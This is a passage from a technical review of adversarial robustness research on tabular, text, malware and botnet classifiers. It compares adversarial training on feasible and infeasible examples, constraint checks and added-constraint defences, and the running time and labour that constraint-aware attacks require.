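Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, ran the first comparison of this kind across several domains. In each domain, they trained one model on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute and another on examples from a realistic attack, then tested both against the realistic attack.

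- For text, the cheap attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells influential words, for example changing "poorly" to "pKorly". The realistic attack was TextFooler, and the model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.
- For botnet traffic, they compared PGD with FENCE on three botnets from CTU-13. None of PGD's examples satisfied the constraints, and all of FENCE's did.
- For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, a genetic search that edits the program file and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. The model was a random forest.

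The table gives robust accuracy in percent against the realistic attack. For malware, the cheap attack shown is PGD.

| Data | No adversarial training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
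| Virut botnet | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on misspellings gave between an eighth and a third of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples did. Training on misspellings for up to 20 epochs instead of five, with new misspellings in each epoch, still did not match the improvement from TextFooler's examples.

Part of that gap comes from testing the TextFooler-trained model against TextFooler itself. Against PWWS, an attack that neither model had trained on, training on misspellings gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave. TextFooler's examples are also only loosely feasible, since people often found that they changed the meaning of the text. The experiment therefore compares misspellings with doubtful synonyms, and cannot show how much strictly valid examples would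 help.

The botnet result is the strongest evidence for training on infeasible examples. Training on PGD examples worked about as well as training on FENCE examples, both in the paper's table and in its text, which gives slightly lower figures. The two attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a network that learned to resist one also resisted the other.

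FENCE is only one attack, however, and MOEVA broke several CTU-13 networks that had fully withstood gradient attacks. Robust accuracy here is measured only on botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Dyrmishi and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which hardly changed after PGD training, but they don't report how many legitimate connections the trained detectors flagged.

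On malware, training with examples that took little compute to generate made almost no difference to robust accuracy, even with 6,000 examples instead of 1,500. MOEVA's examples also made almost no difference, leaving robust accuracy at 75.8%, although they satisfied every written constraint. Satisfying the written constraints is therefore not enough to make an example useful for training.

### Direction and distance

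To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks moved each input. They measured direction by the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes, which is 0 when the changes are at right angles. They also defined an attack's aggressiveness as

$$\frac{D(x, x')}{D(x, x^{nn})},$$

where $D$ is distance, $x'$ is the altered input, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real input that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants.

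| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

They conclude that unrealistic examples help when their direction and distance from the original input are similar to those of realistic examples. This fits the malware result, but it doesn't explain why unrealistic examples worked better on botnets than on text. The directions were about equally similar for the Neris botnet data and the film reviews, and the distances matched much better for the reviews.

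For text, they also report that TextFooler's examples cover a wider area than DeepWordBug's. They measure spread by summing distances instead of averaging them, so the result also grows with the number of successful examples.

The attacks in the malware comparison differ in distance as well as feasibility. AIMED's average change was about 2,000 times as large as PGD's, so PGD's examples might have failed to help only because they were so close to the originals. AIMED's average may also be misleading. The paper's table lists an average aggressiveness of 0.02 for MOEVA with a standard deviation of 629.34, which is impossible for so few examples. That standard deviation probably belongs to AIMED, in which case a few very large changes account for much of AIMED's average.

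PGD cannot attack a random forest directly either, so Dyrmishi and colleagues used it to generate adversarial examples against a neural network. Some of those examples may never have fooled the forest they were meant to strengthen.

### Malicious PDFs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) come closer to isolating the effect of a constraint in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They retrained detectors of malicious PDF files using a simple attack that changes features directly and penalises distance from the original features. They then added one constraint to this attack and retrained again.

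The constraint freezes "conserved" features, which are those that would stop the malware from working if changed by themselves. One example is the feature that records an instruction to run a script when the file opens. An automatic procedure found only eight conserved features among the 6,087 used by the SL2013 detector, and seven among the 961 used by its successor, Hidost.

The test attack was EvadeML, a genetic search that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a real PDF and runs each version to check that it is still malicious. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

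| Detector | Original | Retrained, no constraint | Retrained, conserved features frozen | Retrained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes/no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

SL2013 and Hidost use features of a file's structure, and freezing a few of these features removed most or all of the remaining weakness. PDFRate uses the file's content and properties such as its size, and training on infeasible examples was enough to protect it. Whether feasibility matters in training therefore depends on the features a classifier uses as well as the domain.

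The two-feature example suggests why the constraint helped. The easiest way to make a malicious PDF look harmless may be to delete the feature that marks its script. An attack that can do this is unlikely to find evasions that keep the script, so the detector never learns to recognise them.

Using an incomplete list of constraints may be worse than using none. When Tong and colleagues froze only the JavaScript-related features, SL2013 stopped every EvadeML attack, but Hidost stopped 53%, compared with 70% when no features were frozen.

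Training on real attack files left detectors vulnerable to a different attack. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, a neural network that chooses features to add to a file, while those retrained with frozen conserved features scored 100%. MalGAN works on features and does not build actual files, so this test may favour detectors trained on a feature attack.

An attack that did produce real files gave a similar result. Tong and colleagues rewrote keywords in the PDFs as hexadecimal codes, which PDFRate's software failed to recognise. The numerical version of PDFRate that they had retrained on EvadeML's files caught 30% of the disguised files, while the version retrained on unconstrained feature changes caught all of them.

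For botnets and malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the models trained on realistic examples against the same attack used in training. The PDF results suggest that the 95.2% on AIMED's malware may be a poor guide to robustness against a different realistic attack.

### Weak and strong training attacks

Feasible training examples can also give poor protection if they come from a weak attack. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) retrained their Lending Club network on feasible examples from either C-PGD or MOEVA. To keep the comparison fair, they used only loans for which both attacks had succeeded. The table gives feasible success rates after retraining.

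| Training examples | C-PGD succeeds | MOEVA succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| From C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| From MOEVA | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on MOEVA's examples protected the network better than training on C-PGD's, even against C-PGD attacks. All the training examples were feasible, so feasibility can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how strongly the examples fooled the network. For each loan, MOEVA produced many candidates, and the researchers chose the one that made the network most confident in its mistake.

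Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that a model will not resist stronger attacks if the attack used to train it does not reliably find adversarial examples. They found this problem in several defences that combined adversarial training with another technique, some of which did worse than adversarial training alone.

On CTU-13, retraining on MOEVA's examples cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0.8%, but the network was tested against the same attack it had trained on. On Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues also gave the test attack a budget four times as large as the training budget, so some of the remaining 85.20% success rate may come from changes larger than any the network had learned to resist.

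Retraining also slowed the attack. MOEVA reached an 84% success rate against the original Lending Club network after 12 generations, but needed about 100 generations against the defended ones. An evaluator who stopped after 12 generations would have overestimated the benefit of retraining.

Morris and colleagues compared training on text examples generated under loose and strict constraints. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film reviews, while their version with tighter constraints produced 825. They added each set to the original data and retrained BERT. Neither set changed robustness significantly. TextFooler's examples slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the stricter ones slightly increased it.

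Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on TextFooler's examples for film reviews, and robust accuracy rose from 5.5% to 17.7%. Their result probably differs from that of Morris and colleagues because they generated new examples in every adversarial epoch, while Morris and colleagues generated theirs once. The models differed too, so this explanation is uncertain. Neither experiment compared equal numbers of loose and strict examples, so neither isolates the effect of feasibility.

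### PGD training tested with CAA

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues trained their five types of tabular network on PGD examples and attacked them with CAA, which counts only feasible successes. This directly tests whether ordinary adversarial training protects against feasible attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy on Lending Club before and after adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | CAA, before | CAA, after |
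|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 65.5 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 15.6 | 53.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Training on infeasible examples protected TabTransformer and RLN very well against feasible attacks, but it did little for VIME and ruined STG and TabNet. The same training method on the same loan data can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the network.

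These accuracies cover only loans that ended in default, so TabNet's 0.0% means that it no longer caught any bad loans. A network that failed in the opposite way, by flagging every loan, would score 100% both with and without the attack.

For WiDS, a dataset of intensive-care patients, Simonetto and colleagues tried adding artificial records from CT-GAN, a generator of tabular data, to the training set. Three of the five networks then reached 100% accuracy under attack on patients who died, although the original networks had recognised at most 79.7% of these patients without an attack. The results table omits false alarms, so these three networks may have predicted death for everyone.

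On CTU-13, PGD training raised VIME's accuracy under CAA from 40.8% to 94.0%. RLN's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 97.1%, but the undefended RLN had looked robust until a longer search reduced its accuracy to zero. The defended networks were tested only with the short search, so the 97.1% is weak evidence that the defended RLN is robust.

### Rejecting impossible inputs

A lender could reject impossible applications before the model sees them instead of retraining the model. This works against an attacker who ignores the constraints. In *FraudBench*, this check would have stopped almost all of the prediction flips that the unconstrained attack caused on Lending Club.

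An attacker who knows about the check will look for applications that pass it. In the notation used earlier, a perfect check reduces the share of inputs open to attack from $U^*$ to $F^*$, the true feasible success rate. It cannot reduce the share further because it lets through every possible loan, including those the model misclassifies.

The attacker often does not need to know the rules. For example, the lender's software calculates the instalment, so a check on that value stops evaluators who edit feature vectors but not applicants who fill in a form.

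Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already undergone some form of adaptive test, and circumvented every one using only known techniques. These defences did not include constraint checks for tabular data, but such checks need adaptive tests too, because an attacker has to evade both the model and the check.

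One of their recommendations is to use a consistent loss, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. A penalty for broken constraints can fail this test. In the two-feature example, with a weight of 1 on the penalty, the attack maximises

$$2x_1 - x_2 - |x_1 - x_2|,$$

which equals $x_1$ whenever $x_1 \ge x_2$. The feasible point $(1,1)$ and the infeasible point $(1,-1)$ therefore have the same value. Even a perfect optimiser could return the infeasible one, and the evaluator would wrongly credit the check with stopping the attack. With a weight of 2, the maximum is only at $(1,1)$.

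An attacker may also exploit how a check parses its input. Tong and colleagues built a version of PDFRate that used only its four conserved features, which an attacker supposedly could not change without breaking the malware. After they rewrote the keywords as hexadecimal codes, this version caught none of the files, because the software no longer detected the script that the malware still contained. A version that used all the features and was trained with the conserved ones frozen still caught 98% of the files.

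### Adding constraints as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues proposed making attacks harder by adding constraints in 2021. They choose pairs of influential features that the attacker can change, and add a yes/no feature for each pair:

$$f_e = (\bar f_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\bar f_2 \le x_2).$$

Here $\bar f_1$ and $\bar f_2$ are the averages of the two features in the training data. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so $f_e$ is 1 if exactly one of the two statements is true and 0 otherwise. The model trains with the added features, and the checker rejects any record in which $f_e$ has the wrong value.

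Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average stated income is 70,000. An applicant who asks for 10,000 with an income of 65,000 is below both averages, so $f_e$ is 0. If an attack raises the income to 72,000, it must also change $f_e$ to 1.

The table gives MOEVA's feasible success rate in percent. The attacker knows the added constraints. For the Lending Club network, retraining uses all the available MOEVA examples, so the figure is lower than the earlier 85.20%.

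| Model | No defence | Retraining | Added constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Lending Club | 97.5 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Network, CTU-13 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| Forest, Lending Club | 41.5 | 3.9 | 19.7 | 0.8 |
| Forest, CTU-13 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Forest, malware | 39.3 | 37.7 | 28.5 | 29.0 |
| Forest, phishing | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.0 | 15.9 |

With the added constraints, MOEVA still succeeds on 80.43% of the Lending Club loans, while C-PGD's success rate falls from 9.85% to zero. Testing with C-PGD alone would therefore make the constraints look like a perfect defence. Simonetto and colleagues chose exclusive-or because it is not differentiable, so C-PGD gets no useful gradient showing how to satisfy the rule. C-PGD would be expected to fail when gradients are hidden, so its failure is weak evidence that the loans are safer.

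Hidden gradients have misled evaluators before. k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its designers did this to deprive attackers of useful gradients. For such defences, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying attacks that need only the model's scores or decisions.

MOEVA uses no gradients, so hidden gradients cannot explain the drop from 97.48% to 80.43%, or the drops on random forests. The extra features may have made the models more robust, or they could have made the search harder, because MOEVA now has to change a feature and its matching $f_e$ together.

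A real attacker would not have that difficulty, because the lender calculates $f_e$ from the other two features and every application therefore satisfies the added constraint automatically. The defence can help only by changing how the model classifies applications, since it doesn't rule out any that someone could submit.

The perturbation budget could also create a false gain in measured robustness. On features scaled from 0 to 1, switching $f_e$ uses a distance of 1. If the evaluator counts that distance towards a budget smaller than 1, the attack can never switch $f_e$, so it cannot raise the stated income from 65,000 to 72,000 by itself. A real applicant could make that change at no extra cost.

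A fairer attack would change only the original features, recalculate $f_e$ after each change, and leave $f_e$ out of the distance. This treats the calculation as part of the model, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for processing steps. A simpler check is to take the feasible records that fooled the original network, calculate their added features, and test them on the defended network. This check would be especially useful on CTU-13, where adding constraints cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to zero even though attackers could still send the same traffic.

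### Defences in *FraudBench*

*FraudBench* compares three defences on fraud and credit data. Adversarial training uses examples from CAPGD, apparently without its constraint handling. "Input validation" limits each numerical feature to within three standard deviations of its average. The ensemble averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network.

The table gives PR-AUC under attack. Zeng and colleagues used protocol C2, with projection and a mask for immutable features, on the three datasets that have constraints. They used the unconstrained protocol A on the disguised card data.

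| Dataset | Protocol | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | C2 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | C2 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | C2 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Disguised card data | A | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training did best on all three datasets with constraints. If its training examples were unconstrained, this result is more evidence that infeasible examples can protect against feasible attacks. The differences on the disguised card data are too small compared with the variation between seeds to rank the defences.

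On Lending Club, the defended network scored higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended one did on unaltered loans (0.308). Adversarial training may have improved the network in general, or the ten-step gradient attack may have failed to find the network's weaknesses. The table has no scores for the defended network on unaltered data, and no feasible flips, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A gradient-free search under the same constraints would be a useful test.

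The input validation did not help on any dataset, but it only clips extreme values and does not check constraints. It would leave a loan of 11,000 at 292.14 a month unchanged, because neither value is extreme. The attack also rarely pushes an ordinary value past the clipping limit, because it can move a numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On Sparkov, the validation lowered the score from 0.501 to 0.326, perhaps because unusually large amounts are a sign of fraud and clipping hides them.

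The ensemble's results are harder to explain. On IEEE-CIS, where 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, its score of 0.030 is slightly worse than guessing. The ensemble did far worse than the neural network it contains, even though CAPGD needs gradients and XGBoost does not provide them. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a comparison between models, not as a defence of the neural network.

They tested the defences under only one protocol per dataset, so the table cannot show whether the choice of protocol changes the ranking of defences, as it did for types of model. However, the protocol would determine how well a true constraint check performs. Under protocol B, which in effect applies such a check to an unconstrained attack, the Lending Club score is almost as high as without an attack. Under C2, every altered loan satisfies the constraints, so the check would reject none of them and the score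 would stay at 0.105.

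## Running time, labour and current practice

Filtering may take more time and labour than it appears to. An evaluator can run any ordinary attack and add one check at the end, but most runs may produce nothing usable, and the check needs a list of constraints, as the other treatments do.

### How many runs filtering needs

Suppose each run of an attack has a probability $p$ of producing a record that is both feasible and misclassified, and the runs are independent. The first success then takes $1/p$ runs on average, so $p = 0.001$ means 1,000 runs. The chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

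$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

After 1,000 runs there is still a 37% chance of having found nothing, and it takes about 3,000 runs to bring that down to 5%.

If one run takes time $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success takes $c/p$ on average, so a slower attack can take less time per success if it succeeds more often. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran plain PGD without any repair and their own attack, CaFA, and counted the outputs that were both feasible and misclassified.

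| Data | PGD, filtered | CaFA, repaired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.3% | 58.5% | 195 |
| Bank marketing | 4.9% | 27.3% | 6 |
| Adult | 3.5% | 32.4% | 9 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the two attacks took about the same time per record, so the last column shows roughly how much longer each success took with filtering. The ratios would probably be smaller if PGD had been given a smaller budget.

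These percentages are shares of records, so they don't show how likely another run on the same record is to succeed. A share of 0.3% could mean that every record has a small chance of success on each run, or that 3 records in 1,000 succeed every time and the others never do.

Repeated runs from one record are usually closer to the second case. PGD without a random start gives the same output every time. Random starts add some variety, but the model's gradients tend to move the runs in similar directions. On the loan record, any run that raises the amount and lowers the instalment breaks the repayment formula, no matter where it started within the budget.

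The success rate also depends on how $p$ varies between records. Suppose $p$ is 0.002 for half the records and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.001, but 1,000 independent runs per record would succeed on 43% of the records, compared with 63% if every record had the average chance. More runs could not raise the 43% above 50%, because they never succeed on records where $p$ is zero, as it often is with an exact equation.

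In Zeng and colleagues' Lending Club results, filtering produced 3.7 feasible flips per run and projection with a mask produced 2,832.3. Filtering would need about 765 runs to match that, even if every run succeeded on entirely new records. Both methods take ten steps per run, and projection adds only a little arithmetic to each step.

### How many outputs the filter discards

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* tested seven standard attacks on malicious records from NSL-KDD, an old network intrusion dataset, and found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples were infeasible, depending on the attack. Attacks that change every feature, such as PGD, were least suited to this data. JSMA, which changes a few influential features, looked the most practical.

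Four of the attacks, including PGD, produced no feasible examples against a convolutional neural network (CNN). The study takes this as a sign that complex models are more robust, but a count of zero after filtering out infeasible examples is weak evidence of the CNN's robustness.

The filter repairs some outputs by converting yes/no features to whole numbers before it checks them, so more than 80.3% of the raw outputs may have broken a rule. The text describes this step as rounding, but the printed algorithm "casts" the values to integers, which in many programming languages turns 0.98 into 0. If the code did that, the filter rejected some records that would have passed after rounding.

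For a TCP connection, the filter then checks for a service and a connection status that TCP allows. As printed, it requires at least one of each, so a record with two services could pass. It also has no rule linking bytes, packets and duration. Some accepted records may therefore also be impossible.

The study also tested other models on examples made for a simple neural network and measured "severity", a percentage showing how badly each attack affected them.

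| Target model | Attack | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| CNN | PGD | 54.38 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | Carlini–Wagner | 39.20 | 31.39 |
| k-nearest neighbours | JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |

The increase in the last row is odd, because filtering can only remove successes. Severity after filtering may have been calculated over only the surviving records, or converting values to whole numbers may have changed some predictions. In either case, these figures are not feasible success rates.

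Some attacks use a generative model, trained on real records to produce new ones, in the hope that its outputs will respect the constraints without anyone having to list them. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite tests in which, in the worst case, 99% of the records from such models broke a constraint, though these tests concerned synthetic data in general rather than attacks.

Filtering suits a generator better than it suits PGD, because a generator can draw many independent records quickly. If 1% of them are feasible, the generator needs 100 draws on average to produce a feasible one. That record must still fool the classifier and stay within the perturbation budget.

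### Measured running times

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues timed four constraint-aware attacks on a computing cluster, using 32 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. Each row of the table compares attacks run with the same records, network and budget. The share of records on which CAPGD succeeded is derived from the drop in accuracy it caused.

| Data | Network | CAPGD succeeds on | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
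|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | TabTransformer | 88% | 1 s | 33 s | 75 s | 17 s |
| Phishing | VIME | 39% | 2 s | 32 s | 70 s | 51 s |
| Lending Club | RLN | 99.7% | 1 s | 147 s | 50 s | 10 s |
| Lending Club | STG | 16% | 3 s | 191 s | 60 s | 57 s |
| WiDS | TabNet | 87% | 5 s | 10,472 s | 77 s | 25 s |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 0% | 7 s | 816 s | 157 s | 182 s |

CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD fails, was faster than MOEVA alone in 15 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. The five exceptions were all on the botnet dataset, where CAPGD found no adversarial examples.

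A long running time does not mean a strong attack. On the WiDS network in the table, the graph search BF* ran for almost three hours and left accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA reduced it to 5.3% in 25 seconds.

Simple repairs add almost nothing to running time. Silva and colleagues timed attacks on 1,000 network records, with and without a final repair that rounds values and restores categories. HopSkipJump took 196 seconds with the repair and 193 without, and Boundary Attack took 422 and 420. When the attacks had to make malicious traffic look harmless, Boundary Attack was slightly faster with the repair (385 seconds) than without it (392), so these differences are probably just variation between runs.

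A2PM, the attack designed for tabular data, took only 0.17 seconds for the same 1,000 records and changed far more predictions than the repaired attacks. It uses patterns already collected from the real data, whereas HopSkipJump searches step by step for the classifier's threshold.

Repair with a solver takes much longer. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged running times over 500 records per dataset, attacking one record at a time, which may have disadvantaged methods that can process many at once. Both versions of CaFA were about as fast as plain PGD and faster than C-PGD and MOEVA. The solver was the slowest part of CaFA, but it finished sooner when the attack had changed fewer features.

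Running time depends as much on the type of model as on the attack. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, Square Attack took between 4 and 21 times as long against XGBoost as against the neural network. On the IEEE-CIS payments data, for example, it took 623.4 against XGBoost, 29.5 against the neural network and 783.2 against the ensemble, presumably in seconds. HopSkipJump required too much computation to run in full, and they did not run it on Sparkov at all.

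To save computation, they also used a random tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. For the anonymised card data, this leaves about 5,700 test transactions, only about 10 of them fraudulent. So few frauds probably explain why the scores on this dataset varied so much between seeds. Adding test data might have helped more than adding another attack.

Running times from different studies are not comparable, because CAA's times cover a whole set of records, CaFA's times cover a single record, and the studies used different models and constraints. Only comparisons within one study are safe, such as CAA with MOEVA on the same network or HopSkipJump with and without repair.

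### The labour of writing and checking constraints

An evaluator who filters out infeasible adversarial examples has to write a constraint checker, which is often the most laborious part of a constraint-aware evaluation. A constraint-aware attack can then take little extra work, because CAPGD and MOEVA use the same rules as the checker.

Some constraints take little effort to write. For Lending Club, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's bounds to its lowest and highest values in the training data. This is quick, but it makes any loan larger than those in the training data infeasible. Many of the 360 relations for the botnet data repeat the same rule for different ports, so a short program can generate them.

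Other constraints need someone who knows the domain. For Lending Club, the team had to go through 151 original features and remove those a lender would not yet know when the borrower applies, before they could decide which features a borrower cannot change and write the relations. For phishing addresses, they wrote 14 relations, half of them of the form "if the address contains 'http', it must contain a slash".

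The rules can also contradict each other. For example, an upper bound on the instalment, taken from the training data, may be lower than the repayment formula requires for a large loan at a high rate. Simonetto and colleagues warn that such conflicts can lead to invalid adversarial examples when the perturbation budget is large.

Mining the constraints from data replaces some of this work with computation. With Valiant's algorithm, ten features with six possible values each give about 60 million candidate rules, and an eleventh would raise that to 363 million. Checking denial constraints takes a lot of computation because they compare records in pairs. Checking one altered record from the bank data against 5,000 constraints and all 39,000 or so training records would take almost 200 million comparisons, so Ben-Tov and colleagues kept only one comparison record per constraint.

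Ben-Tov and colleagues still had to inspect different rankings of the mined constraints by hand to decide how to weight the ranking criteria. They also had to write five true rules themselves, such as "a web address cannot contain more digits than characters", to measure the quality of the phishing constraints.

Testing on real objects takes the most work per example. Ben-Tov and colleagues edited 11 phishing pages by hand, but first they had to write code to calculate the features, because the dataset didn't include it. They then repeated the editing for the outputs of several attacks. Few evaluators could do this for a thousand records, but testing a handful of records can reveal missing constraints, as it did here.

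### What published studies do

Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2025 review counts how many of 53 studies of tabular attacks took each kind of constraint into account.

| Constraints considered | Studies |
|---|---|
| Any | 44 |
| Feature types and ranges | 38 |
| Immutable features | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three kinds | 13 |

Most researchers consider feasibility, but only about a quarter of the studies cover all three kinds of constraint. Constraints on relations between features are the least common, probably because they are the hardest to specify and enforce.

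Of the 28 studies that consider relations, 19 enforce them explicitly. Researchers wrote the rules by hand in 14 of these and extracted them automatically in the other five, one of which also used manual inspection. Thirteen studies use a model, usually a generative one, to learn the relations implicitly. At least four studies must do both, since the two groups total 32.

The review includes only studies that introduce a new attack, and it leaves out those that alter real objects before calculating their features. The counts therefore describe what attack designers do, and people who run a standard attack on their own model may consider constraints less often.

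Running time gets less attention than feasibility. Only 18 of the studies consider efficiency, and 24 do not mention it. Some report seconds per step, while others report the number of queries or the success rate within an hour. If a lender blocks repeated applications, the number of queries matters more to an attacker than running time.

Only 21 of the 61 attacks in the review have public code. An evaluator who wants to use one of the others has to rebuild it, and the rebuilt version may be weaker than the original.

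### Which attack to run first

These costs favour running a cheap constraint-aware attack on every record and a slower search only on the records that remain. If the first attack takes time $T_1$ and succeeds on a share $s$ of the records, and the search takes $T_2$ on all of them, the total is roughly

$$T_1 + (1-s)\,T_2 .$$

The first attack saves time if $s$ is larger than $T_1/T_2$, so for the TabTransformer phishing network, CAPGD needs to succeed on only 1 record in 75. The formula gives about 10 seconds for CAA on that network, but CAA took 17, probably because starting the search and checking the outputs also take time.

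Running another attack before MOEVA adds little time, even when that first attack fails. On the five botnet-detection networks, CAA took 8% to 16% longer than MOEVA alone. Simonetto and colleagues put the overhead below 14%, but they report 182 seconds for CAA and 157 for MOEVA on TabNet, an overhead of 16%.

Running CAPGD, the first attack, for longer is rarely worthwhile. Raising it from 10 steps to 100 lowered CAA's measured robust accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. A longer MOEVA search lowered it in only 4 of the 20 combinations, but these included the two botnet networks whose accuracy fell to almost zero. For one of them, RLN, MOEVA's standard 100 generations took 98 seconds. If time grows in proportion, 1,000 generations would take about 16 minutes, which is worth spending to find out that an apparently robust detector is almost completely vulnerable.

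Using a larger population stopped MOEVA from discarding successful examples but took 3.4 times as long, so saving each success as it appears should be much faster.

CAPGD cannot directly attack tree models such as XGBoost. For these models, a quick method such as A2PM could run first, followed by MOEVA on the remaining records, but the published timings do not include this combination.

Running time is a bigger problem in adversarial training, because the attack has to run again on every batch of training data. Ben-Tov and colleagues warn that CaFA may be too slow for this and suggest speeding up or relaxing the solver's repair. Developers may therefore have to train on examples that are faster to generate and use the slow search only to test the finished model.
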